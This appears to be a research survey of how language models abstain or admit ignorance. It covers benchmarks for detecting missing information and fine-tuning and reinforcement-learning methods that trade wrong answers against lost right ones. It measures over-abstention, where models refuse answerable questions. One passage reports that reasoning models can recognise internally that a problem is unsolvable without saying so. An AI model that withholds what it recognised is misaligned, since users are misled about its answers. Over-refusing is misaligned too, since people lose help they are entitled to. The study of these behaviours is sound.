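The strongest models can do very well on some tests of abstention. *CausalDS* (2026) gives AI agents data-analysis tasks, some of which call for abstention. GPT-6 Astra abstained correctly every time on one group of these tasks. Other models' results varied more between kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 86.7% of the abstention tasks about whether the data could reveal a causal effect, but only 11.1% of those that asked it to estimate the effect.

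*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high rate of abstention can be misleading. It uses 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each in two versions, one that includes the correct option and one that replaces it with a wrong option. Both versions offer the choice to abstain.

| Model | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option removed | Difference (percentage points) |
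|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |

Across the eight models tested, removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. ChatGPT Astra often abstained when the correct option was missing, but it abstained nearly as often when the correct option was there, so its results on the questions without a correct option overstate how well it notices absence.

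A model can recognize that the correct option is missing only if it knows the correct answer, so most of ChatGPT Astra's abstentions probably reflected not knowing the answer rather than recognizing that it was absent. They are not necessarily over-abstentions, since the model might have answered wrongly had it guessed. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic experts reviewed them, so some of the options marked correct may be wrong.

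### From a score to a cause

Suppose a model invents a pet deposit for 40% of leases that don't set one. It may have seen too few training examples in which the requested information was absent, learned that guessing is rewarded, or misread the leases. All three causes would produce the same score, but they need different remedies.

Matched pairs of prompts, identical except that one lacks a clause, can test whether a model responds to the clause's absence. If the model abstains only when the clause is missing, the omission caused the abstention. If it abstains equally often on both prompts, it is not responding to the omission. Neither result shows which training examples led to the behaviour, and Wilcox and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about training from their results.

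A test that checks only final answers also can't distinguish a model that missed a gap from one that noticed it and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution without saying so. A high score can be ambiguous too. Tülu 3 was trained partly on examples from CoCoNot, which also supplies some of AbstentionBench's questions, so it may do well on those because they resemble its training data.

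Comparing a model before and after reasoning training comes closer to identifying a cause, because both versions share their pretraining. But reasoning training changes the examples, the rewards and the form of the answers at once. To isolate the effect of training on examples where the requested information is absent, researchers need to train copies of one model on data that differ only in those examples, then test them on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

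## Tests of noticing a gap and judging what it shows

To report honestly that a lease has no pet clause, a model has to notice that the clause is missing and then judge whether its absence supports answering "no" or only "unknown". A model might notice that none of the four attached pages mentions pets, for example, but wrongly conclude that the tenant owes no deposit. Researchers have mostly tested these two skills separately.

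### Finding the missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 tests use poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The model needs no outside knowledge, and a simple program could solve every test by comparing the two versions.

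The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model lists with the share of listed lines that really are missing. If ten lines are missing and the model lists twelve, eight of them correctly, its F1 is 2 × 8 / (10 + 12), or 73%. A model that listed every line of the original would score about 18%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 95% | 31% | 71% |
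| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 91% | 36% | 67% |
| o3-mini, with reasoning | 65% | 78% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 58% | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 48% | 39% | 42% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5% | 22% | 17% | 15% |

Added lines were much easier to find than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on pull requests. The same models had scored 30% to 74% on missing lines of poetry and 29% to 36% on missing lines of code. The choice of insertions may explain part of the difference, since a line from Harry Potter stands out in a block of code.

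Reasoning helped only a little, raising Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. It added about 8,000 tokens per test, roughly three times the average length of the original documents (2,700 tokens). The models may have been writing the document out again to find the gaps.

In a follow-up, Fu and colleagues removed up to half of each document, and models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, especially with poems and numbers. Their explanation is that heavy cutting leaves runs of consecutive missing lines, which a model can copy without a break, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it. The scoring could also contribute, because careless answers are penalized less when more is missing. Listing every line of the original earns 18% when a tenth of the lines are missing but 67% when half are. By this pattern, a lease that lacks a single clause is among the harder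 cases.

Scores for newer models are scarce. On the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, Gemini 2.5 Flash still leads the 14 models listed, and the top four entries are all versions of it or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models date from 2025, so the scores may not reflect what current models can do.

### Why gaps might be hard to notice

Marking the gaps raised scores considerably. When Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had removed a line, the average score rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, though less. These placeholders make absence visible, like "none" written on a form or a missing-value indicator in a patient record.

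The proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier text. For each token it processes, the model computes a query, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens in the copy and therefore no keys for a query to match, but a placeholder left where the line was does have keys.

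Fu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and leave direct tests of attention inside a model to future work. The placeholder experiment is weak evidence for it, because a placeholder also shows that a line is missing and where, which would help a person comparing two long poems too.

Networks can register the absence of a specific concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative connection from a detector for the concept, plus another input that keeps it active when the concept is absent. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, which can identify an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout.

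Attention can also make a feature's activation depend on a word being absent. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes cases where one word activates a feature inside a language model unless a second word draws attention away from the first. In one case the second word is "twitter", so a strong activation implies that "twitter" does not appear in the text.

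These mechanisms detect the absence of one particular thing. The tenant's question names what to look for, a pet deposit, so it should be easier to answer than an open request to find whatever is missing.

### Omissions in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared open and specific checks on AI-written notes on medical consultations. Usually, a second model, called a judge, checks such notes by reading the transcript and the note and looking for problems. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in the notes.

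The main test used 495 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 293 pairs the copy left out a fact, such as a drug allergy, and in 202 it added or altered one. Judges of eight designs scored each note separately. Depending on the design, they gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered facts and in 50% to 63% of the pairs with omissions, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

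In practice, a judge sees one note, with no correct copy to compare it with. Fox and colleagues tried changing what the judges checked, how they answered, how many times they were asked and how the prompt was worded, and used a program to search for better prompts. Most of these changes made the judges flag more notes or fewer, but none made them reliable at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. The first two rows of this table show typical results, and the last two show what worked better.

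| Judge | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, asked once | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Score out of ten, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check in one prompt, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The better methods list the facts that the transcript establishes, then check whether the note contains each one. This replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with about 40 specific ones, such as whether the note records an allergy to clindamycin. Placeholders would not help here, because inserting one requires already knowing where the gap is.

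Both methods still missed most of the omissions. The single prompt caught 53% of the facts that were completely absent from the note, but only 7% of those that still appeared elsewhere in the note. The second group arguably shouldn't count as missing.

The list alone brought only part of the improvement, and the judge did best when it gave a separate verdict on each fact rather than one overall impression. On a smaller set of 131 omissions, an ordinary judge gave the incomplete note the lower score in 57% of pairs. The figure was 63% with the list of facts in the prompt, 67% with more room to reason but no list, and 79% with separate verdicts.

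Fox and colleagues built their test from similar lists of facts, which could favour this method. But a simpler listing procedure with its own prompts did about as well on the same pairs, so that similarity probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same imbalance outside medicine. Models reviewing answer keys caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to think of the missing item, whereas an extra item is already on the page. The models were also much better at judging whether a given word fitted a rule than at picking out every word on a list that did. Reasoning before answering nearly closed this second gap for GPT-5.1, so at least some of the difficulty comes from answering in one pass.

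People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and roughly the same share of the planted factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

### When a gap supports "no"

After a model detects that something is missing, it must infer what the absence shows. Database designers face the same problem. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the database does not record is false, so someone who is not on an airline's passenger list is not booked on the flight. Under the open-world assumption, anything unrecorded is unknown, so someone who is not in your address book may still have a phone. Designers can also declare some parts of a database complete and apply the open-world assumption to the rest.

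The rule for a justified negative determines this choice separately for each question. Evidence can fail to meet the rule in two ways, and the conference example from Min and colleagues shows both. The question is whether any paper in any track has "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the listed titles contains the phrase.

| Source of the titles | Complete for its own scope? | Does its scope contain the question's? | Answer |
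|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search across all tracks | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

A matching paper could be missing from the 20 search results because it ranked 21st, or from the main-track index because it is in another track. Only the index of the whole conference rules out both possibilities.

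The benchmark built on this rule, CROWN-QA, has 2,500 matched pairs about subjects such as student records, grant rules and medical contraindications. The two versions in a pair have the same question and listed facts but describe the source differently, so the correct answer is "no" for one and "unknown" for the other. In half the pairs, the source for the "unknown" version is incomplete, and in the other half it is complete for the wrong scope. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly.

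Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models with several prompts. Each cell shows the rate of over-closure (an unjustified "no"), followed by the rate of under-closure (an unnecessary "unknown").

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
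| Rule, with a review of the first answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |

Without the rule, all three models leaned towards an unjustified "no". Gemma came close to making the closed-world assumption everywhere.

Some prompts mainly replaced one type of error with the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if unsure halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure, and the share of pairs it got right fell from 60% to 57%. Asking each model to review its first answer shifted Qwen's errors further in the same direction but made Gemma answer "no" more often.

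Stating the rule and asking for reasoning together raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 43% to 68% for Qwen, from 48% to 80% for Haiku and from 23% to 71% for Gemma. For Qwen, compared with stating the rule alone, adding the request for reasoning raised accuracy by 9 points when the evidence justified "no" but lowered it by 11 points when the source was complete for the wrong scope.

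In the hardest pairs, the model had to infer whether each source was complete from its type, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest". When the models were given the rule and allowed to reason, they got about 95% or more of the pairs right if the text said whether each source was complete. They got only 6% to 15% right if they had to infer it, usually treating both sources as complete. The correct answers come from how the researchers built the examples, not from human judgments, and some readers might dispute whether an "update bulletin" is necessarily incomplete.

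In another version, the models wrote down the question's scope and what the evidence covered before giving a verdict. In the wrong responses, the first mistake was most often in describing what the evidence covered (45% to 72%, depending on the model). This suggests that the models often misjudge the source before they apply the rule.

### Why always abstaining fails

A model trained to abstain whenever it finds no answer would have perfect abstention recall on AbstentionBench. On CROWN-QA it would have 50% accuracy and no correct pairs, the same as a model that always answers "no". In database terms, the abstaining model applies the open-world assumption to every question.

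In one test on real documents, Min and colleagues asked Qwen whether a phrase appeared in any title in two collections of conference papers. They gave it the titles from both collections, from only one, or from an incomplete selection of both. The phrase never appeared in any of them. When the prompt stated the rule without asking for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" every time. This was correct for the two-thirds of questions where titles were missing, but Qwen never answered "no" when it had all the titles.

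With reasoning, Qwen correctly answered "no" for 89% of the complete lists but "unknown" for only 67% of the incomplete selections. Gemma, given the same prompt, correctly answered "no" for every complete list but also wrongly answered "no" for 97% of the incomplete selections.

Absence cases whose answer is always "unknown" could therefore teach a model to abstain without teaching it to judge the evidence. Matched pairs would be better training material, because the model could get both answers right only by checking what the source covers. Min and colleagues changed only the prompts, so their results don't show whether training on such pairs would work.

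## Fine-tuning experiments that add absence cases

Fine-tuning experiments can test the first hypothesis directly by changing only the absence cases in a model's training data. Most of these experiments use questions about general facts, so the missing item is a fact the model never learned rather than a clause absent from a document.

### A default response to unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note that any fine-tuning set is likely to include questions about things the model did not learn in pretraining. The model can't work out the answers, but it can reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. They call this kind of answer a "blind guess" and predict that the model will give one whenever a user asks about something unfamiliar.

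When fine-tuning examples ask about facts the model has never seen, the best blind guess gives each response the same probability as its share of those examples. For example, if a developer pairs 100 questions about unfamiliar birthdays with the true dates, the best guess spreads its probability over the calendar. If the developer pairs all 100 with "I don't know", the best guess is "I don't know". If only 30 have that response, the model should give it 30% of the time.

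Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right answer a low probability. In the first copy's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second copy's, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both sets. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split between the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

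Another experiment compared three models trained on TriviaQA. The first was trained on the true answer to every question. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and the third was trained to give that answer equally often but regardless of familiarity. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model mostly gave wrong answers and the second mostly abstained. The third abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The number of absence cases therefore matters less than whether they match the questions that are unfamiliar to the model. Ordinary text can't provide that match, which is one reason abstentions in pretraining data are not enough.

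The account may not apply when information is missing from a document. In the experiment by Joren and colleagues, more than a third of the training examples with insufficient passages had "I don't know" as the answer. If the model had learned its blind guesses from these examples, it should often have abstained, but it almost never did. It may not have learned to tell insufficient passages from sufficient ones.

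### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size. They sampled 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S and called a fact unknown if the right answer never appeared. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned the unknown ones. A line fitted to their results predicts 44% accuracy for a model that has learned a training set of only known facts, and 29% for one that has learned only unknown facts.

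In a second experiment, half the training facts were unknown to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The model trained on the original answers attempted every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled answers attempted 58.7% and got 61.8% of those right, which is 36.3% of all questions. Relabelling therefore reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all questions, but it also reduced right answers by about 7 percentage points.

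Gekhman and colleagues think that unknown facts teach a model to give answers it has no basis for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the drop in accuracy with newer models but found a different cause. They taught a small Qwen model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes for names. After a million realistic names, the model's accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points, but after a million codes it fell by at most 4. A habit of guessing should have developed equally in both cases, so the realistic names seem to have interfered with the model's memory of similar real ones. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during training reduced the original drop from about 15 points to 2.

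This result concerns facts the model used to know, so it doesn't rule out a learned habit of guessing on facts the model never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for such a habit in *Stick to What You Know*. They broke the training answers for Qwen 3 4B into single claims and tested which ones the model could already recall. They then trained three versions on the same prompts, with the same 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, changing only how many of the factual claims in the answers the model already knew. Each version then wrote biographies of 500 people.

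| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Answers containing unknown claims almost cancelled the effect of the refusals, as the blind-guess account predicts. Adding absence cases to a large fine-tuning set may therefore do little if the other examples still train the model to state things it doesn't know. The test covered one small model, and the answers with no known claims were also shorter.

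### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) turned relabelling into a general method. The developer finds the training questions that the model answers wrongly, then fine-tunes the model to express uncertainty on those and answer the rest. The paper reports that this ability to refuse carried over to other tasks, and calls it a "meta-skill". Many later methods build on R-Tuning, including the one in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues). Meta also trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it kept answering wrongly.

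*ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of training questions matters a great deal. Its version, ConfQA, fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on only 3,000 questions about single facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The training response is the correct answer if the model's own answer is right, and "I am unsure about the answer" otherwise. In both training and use, the prompt also includes an instruction to answer only if confident. The table shows results on SimpleQA and on CRAG, a set of factual questions that includes some requiring reasoning.

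| Model | SimpleQA: right / wrong | CRAG: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.0% / 35.9% | 58.7% / 25.7% |
| Before training, with the cautious prompt | 16.8% / 35.2% | 57.5% / 20.2% |
| R-Tuning on MMLU | 20.3% / 41.7% | 57.8% / 25.1% |
| R-Tuning on DBpedia | 3.7% / 13.0% | 31.6% / 13.4% |
| ConfQA | 4.9% / 2.1% | 39.4% / 4.4% |
| ConfQA, without the cautious prompt in use | 17.3% / 26.8% | 57.0% / 23.4% |

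R-Tuning on MMLU made no useful difference on either test, so the meta-skill it teaches does not always transfer. The model trained with ConfQA made very few errors with the cautious prompt, but lost most of that gain without it. The same prompt had little effect on the untrained model, so the training seems to have taught the model to follow an instruction about confidence more than to be cautious in general.

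The model trained with rewards in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) depended even more strongly on the prompt. Half the training prompts told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

### Cutting out what the model gets wrong

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a method that edits a partly correct answer instead of replacing all of it with "I don't know", which would discard what the model does know. The pretrained model attempts each training prompt, and a larger model compares the attempt with reference material to find the errors. In a biography, HALT deletes each wrong fact. In a mathematical solution, later steps depend on earlier ones, so HALT deletes everything from the first error onward and ends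 with "Unsure from here".

The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and the developer can make it more cautious by basing the training answer on a weaker attempt. The researchers used a cautious setting to train one version of Llama 3 70B on biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming. On average, 87% of its statements were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, its correct statements covered only 25% of a full answer, about half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning.

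Shorter answers give a model fewer chances to be wrong, so the researchers also trained on answers whose endings they cut, without checking for errors, to match HALT's average length. HALT usually balanced correctness and completeness better, which suggests that the model learned something about where its errors begin.

HALT's biographies usually don't show where it removed something, which recreates the original problem of unrecorded absence. If a biography gives no birthplace, the reader can't tell whether the model lacked the information or left it out. A variant for the other three subjects keeps the doubtful steps and labels them as uncertain. It improved the correctness of the unlabelled steps by a similar amount, and its answers were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

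### Questions about things that do not exist

R-Tuning, ConfQA and HALT all require testing what a particular model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoid this by asking about invented terms, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", which no model can know. They searched for 909 candidate terms, including variants in spelling and word order, on Google, Bing and Brave and in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, and kept 676.

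The HypoTermInstruct dataset contains 11,151 questions on 20 topics, with separate topics and terms for training and testing. Some questions mention only real terms, while others mention a real term and an invented one. A good response to a question with an invented term explains the real term and admits that the other does not seem to exist, so a model can't succeed by refusing every question. Three large models wrote the responses, and the researchers kept those that mentioned both terms, admitted that the invented one did not exist and did not deny the real one.

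The control data consisted of about 69,000 examples from seven general instruction datasets. The experimental data replaced 8,961 of these (12.9%) with HypoTermInstruct examples. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each in a base version, which had only been pretrained, and an instruct version, which had been trained further. For each of these four models, they picked 100 random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate. They used each combination to train the model once on each dataset, which gave 400 matched pairs of runs. The table shows the median change from control to experimental data, in percentage points.

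| Measure | Llama base | Llama instruct | Gemma base | Gemma instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on new invented terms | +0.19 | +1.15 | +24.95 | +25.91 |
| Factual accuracy of biographies | +0.39 | +0.86 | +0.69 | +0.61 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Safety | −1.87 | −0.58 | −2.29 | −0.46 |
| Real terms: model says it lacks information | +0.10 | +0.19 | +1.84 | +1.41 |
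| Real terms: response doesn't mention them | −1.99 | −1.65 | −5.19 | −3.01 |

Only Gemma made large gains on invented terms. Its responses on that test also grew 42% to 49% longer, which could have raised the score a little, since a good response has to mention both terms. All four models improved on the biography test, which has no planted invented terms, but by less than one point. General knowledge declined slightly, and the losses in safety were statistically significant only for the base models. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel attribute the safety losses to the fine-tuning data, which train a model to help when it is confident but include no refusals of harmful requests.

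To explain the difference between Llama and Gemma, the researchers examined the models' internal activity and the weights that training had changed. After the training, simple classifiers could use that activity to distinguish real from invented terms more accurately. In one example, the model's next-to-last layers favoured the false word "actor" and the final layers switched to the correct "musician", while the control model kept "actor". The researchers conclude that the training adds a late filter on uncertain statements and leaves the underlying knowledge intact. Their evidence is that the direction that marks uncertainty in the model's activity is almost perpendicular to the directions for knowledge and safety. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too.

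Training changed only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In Gemma, the adapters trained on the two datasets differed mainly in one component, but in Llama they differed almost everywhere. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel argue that the new behaviour was therefore spread too widely across Llama's adapter, leaving less capacity for other skills. If this explanation is right, Llama should gain more with a larger adapter, which can be checked because the runs used adapters of different sizes.

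The control data also don't show how much of Gemma's improvement came from learning to admit ignorance, because the general examples that HypoTermInstruct replaced did not share its question format. A closer control would use the same number of questions in HypoTermInstruct's format, with only real terms.

### A list, a skill or a style

A model that abstains more after fine-tuning could have memorised which questions to decline, learned to recognise when it lacks an answer, or picked up a general habit of refusing. Each possibility predicts different results:

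| What the model learned | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A list of unknown facts | It abstains only on questions from training | Ask new questions from other sources |
| A style of refusal | It abstains as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones | Compare abstention on both kinds of question |
| A way of recognising ignorance | It abstains more often as questions become less familiar | Use new questions with a range of familiarity |

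The successful methods generalized beyond their training examples. Kang et al. and Gekhman et al. tested their models on new questions, and ConfQA reduced errors on three datasets it was not trained on.

Separating recognition from style is harder. Kang and colleagues did this most clearly by training one model with randomly placed "I don't know" labels. That model learned a style, while a model whose labels followed familiarity learned to recognise unfamiliar questions. ConfQA also shows evidence of recognition, since it abstained more often on obscure subjects than on popular ones. For long answers, the random cuts in the HALT experiment separate learning to be brief from learning where to stop.

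Gemma clearly learned to distinguish invented terms from real ones, with few extra refusals of the real ones. But it might have learned to detect names that sound made up, rather than terms it has no information about. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether behaviour on invented concepts predicts how a model handles rare real ones. Researchers could test this by asking the trained models about obscure real terms. A model that can detect gaps in its knowledge would say that it doesn't know these terms, while one that had learned to spot invented names would either make up an explanation or wrongly deny that the terms exist (over-closure, an unjustified "no").

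The abstention rate alone can't show whether this fine-tuning worked. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* points out that simple refusal-based measures depend heavily on how often a model refuses overall, and proposes an index of how accurately a model's refusals match what it doesn't know.

### The cost in over-abstention

If the first hypothesis is right, absence cases should not cause over-abstention. The fairest test compares two copies of a model trained on the same questions, one with the true answer to every question and the other with an admission of ignorance wherever the model lacked the answer. Three of the experiments include such a pair. The table gives figures for two of them, ConfQA and the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, but not for the third, by Kang and colleagues, who plotted their results as a chart. In each cell, the first figure is for the copy trained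 on true answers and the second is for the copy trained on absence cases.

| Experiment | Test questions | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | Wikipedia facts | 57.0% → 22.4% | 43.0% → 36.3% |
| ConfQA | DBpedia | 49.2% → 5.2% | 48.0% → 31.5% |
| ConfQA | IMDb film facts | 54.5% → 4.2% | 41.2% → 32.5% |
| ConfQA | SimpleQA | 68.4% → 2.1% | 17.8% → 4.9% |
| ConfQA | CRAG | 32.1% → 4.4% | 53.7% → 39.4% |

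Training on absence cases greatly reduced errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but in every row the copy trained on them also gave fewer right answers. The training prevented two to six wrong answers for each right answer lost.

The trade-off is less favourable for a developer whose model already abstains sometimes. Compared with Llama 3.1 before training, ConfQA prevented only 1.0 to 2.2 wrong answers for each right answer lost. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains (L = 1), ConfQA improves the score on all four collections, but by only 0.3 points per hundred questions on DBpedia. On CRAG, the untrained model with the cautious prompt scores 37 and ConfQA scores 35. ConfQA's advantage grows quickly as the penalty for wrong answers rises. With L = 3, it scores 26 on CRAG, while the untrained model with the cautious prompt scores −3.

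A stricter rule for choosing absence cases makes the model lose more right answers. Huang and colleagues also tried a method called IDK, which trains the model to answer a question only if it was right in at least four of five attempts. Errors fell to 1.5% or less on every collection, but right answers on CRAG fell from 58.7% to 20.7%. The choice of training questions can also reduce right answers. When they trained ConfQA on MMLU questions instead of questions about single facts, it got only 7.0% of CRAG right.

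Becker and colleagues measured refusals on an equal mix of genuine questions and questions in which a made-up word replaced a real one. Their cautious version of Qwen 3 4B refused 79% of the altered questions, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also refused 47% of the genuine questions, compared with 24%. Some of those refusals were justified, because a model this small would have answered many of the genuine questions wrongly.

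The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports training models to admit ignorance and to refuse harmful requests. Teaching safety refusals first and admissions of ignorance second substantially reduced correct answers and general ability. The opposite order preserved them, and the models still learned both kinds of refusal.

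## Reinforcement-learning experiments that reward or punish abstention

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own responses instead of giving it responses to imitate, so an experimenter can change how many training questions call for abstention without changing the score abstention receives, and vice versa.

### Why solvable problems train abstention away

Suppose every training problem has an answer and only the right answer scores. "Cannot be determined" then always scores zero. If a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, training makes those two answers more likely and everything else less likely, including any abstentions. If no attempt is right, all eight score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Training this way can make abstention less likely but never more likely, which may be why reasoning training reduced it on AbstentionBench.

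Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions, in some cases by 80% or more in relative terms. Before training, each model's abstention rate averaged about 20% or less across the sets of unanswerable questions, though rates on single sets could be higher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 30% to 8% on a set of unanswerable word problems.

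To repair the damage, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems so that they had no answer. The model could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. For example, a problem about subsets of {1, 2, …, 2015} became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged 87% of the sample correct.

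They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. A response scored 1 if it correctly answered a solvable problem or said "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The table compares ordinary training with training on the 10% mixture. The last column shows the average over five sets of solvable problems.

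| Model | Abstained on new unanswerable mathematics | Abstained on SelfAware | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

The three larger models learned to abstain, which lowered their accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The largest losses, up to 10 points, were on a competition with only 40 problems.

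SelfAware's questions are about the world, not mathematics, and Shi and colleagues take the gains there as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. The solvable problems rule this out for mathematics, but the evaluation included no answerable factual questions that could rule it out elsewhere.

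They also varied the share of unanswerable problems in training. At 1%, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on less than 20% of unanswerable questions, compared with about 80% when the share was 10% and 95% when it was 30% or 50%. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems to 45% when half were unanswerable. The smallest model abstained little until the share reached 30%. Because each unanswerable problem replaced a solvable one, a larger share also meant training on fewer solvable problems, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

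### Scoring an abstention above an error

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the scores instead of the questions. It gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compares this with a binary reward that gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers.

Their training method samples a group of responses to each question and compares them with one another. Each response gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model answers a question four times, with one right answer, one abstention and two errors:

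| Response | Two-way score | Advantage | Three-way score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
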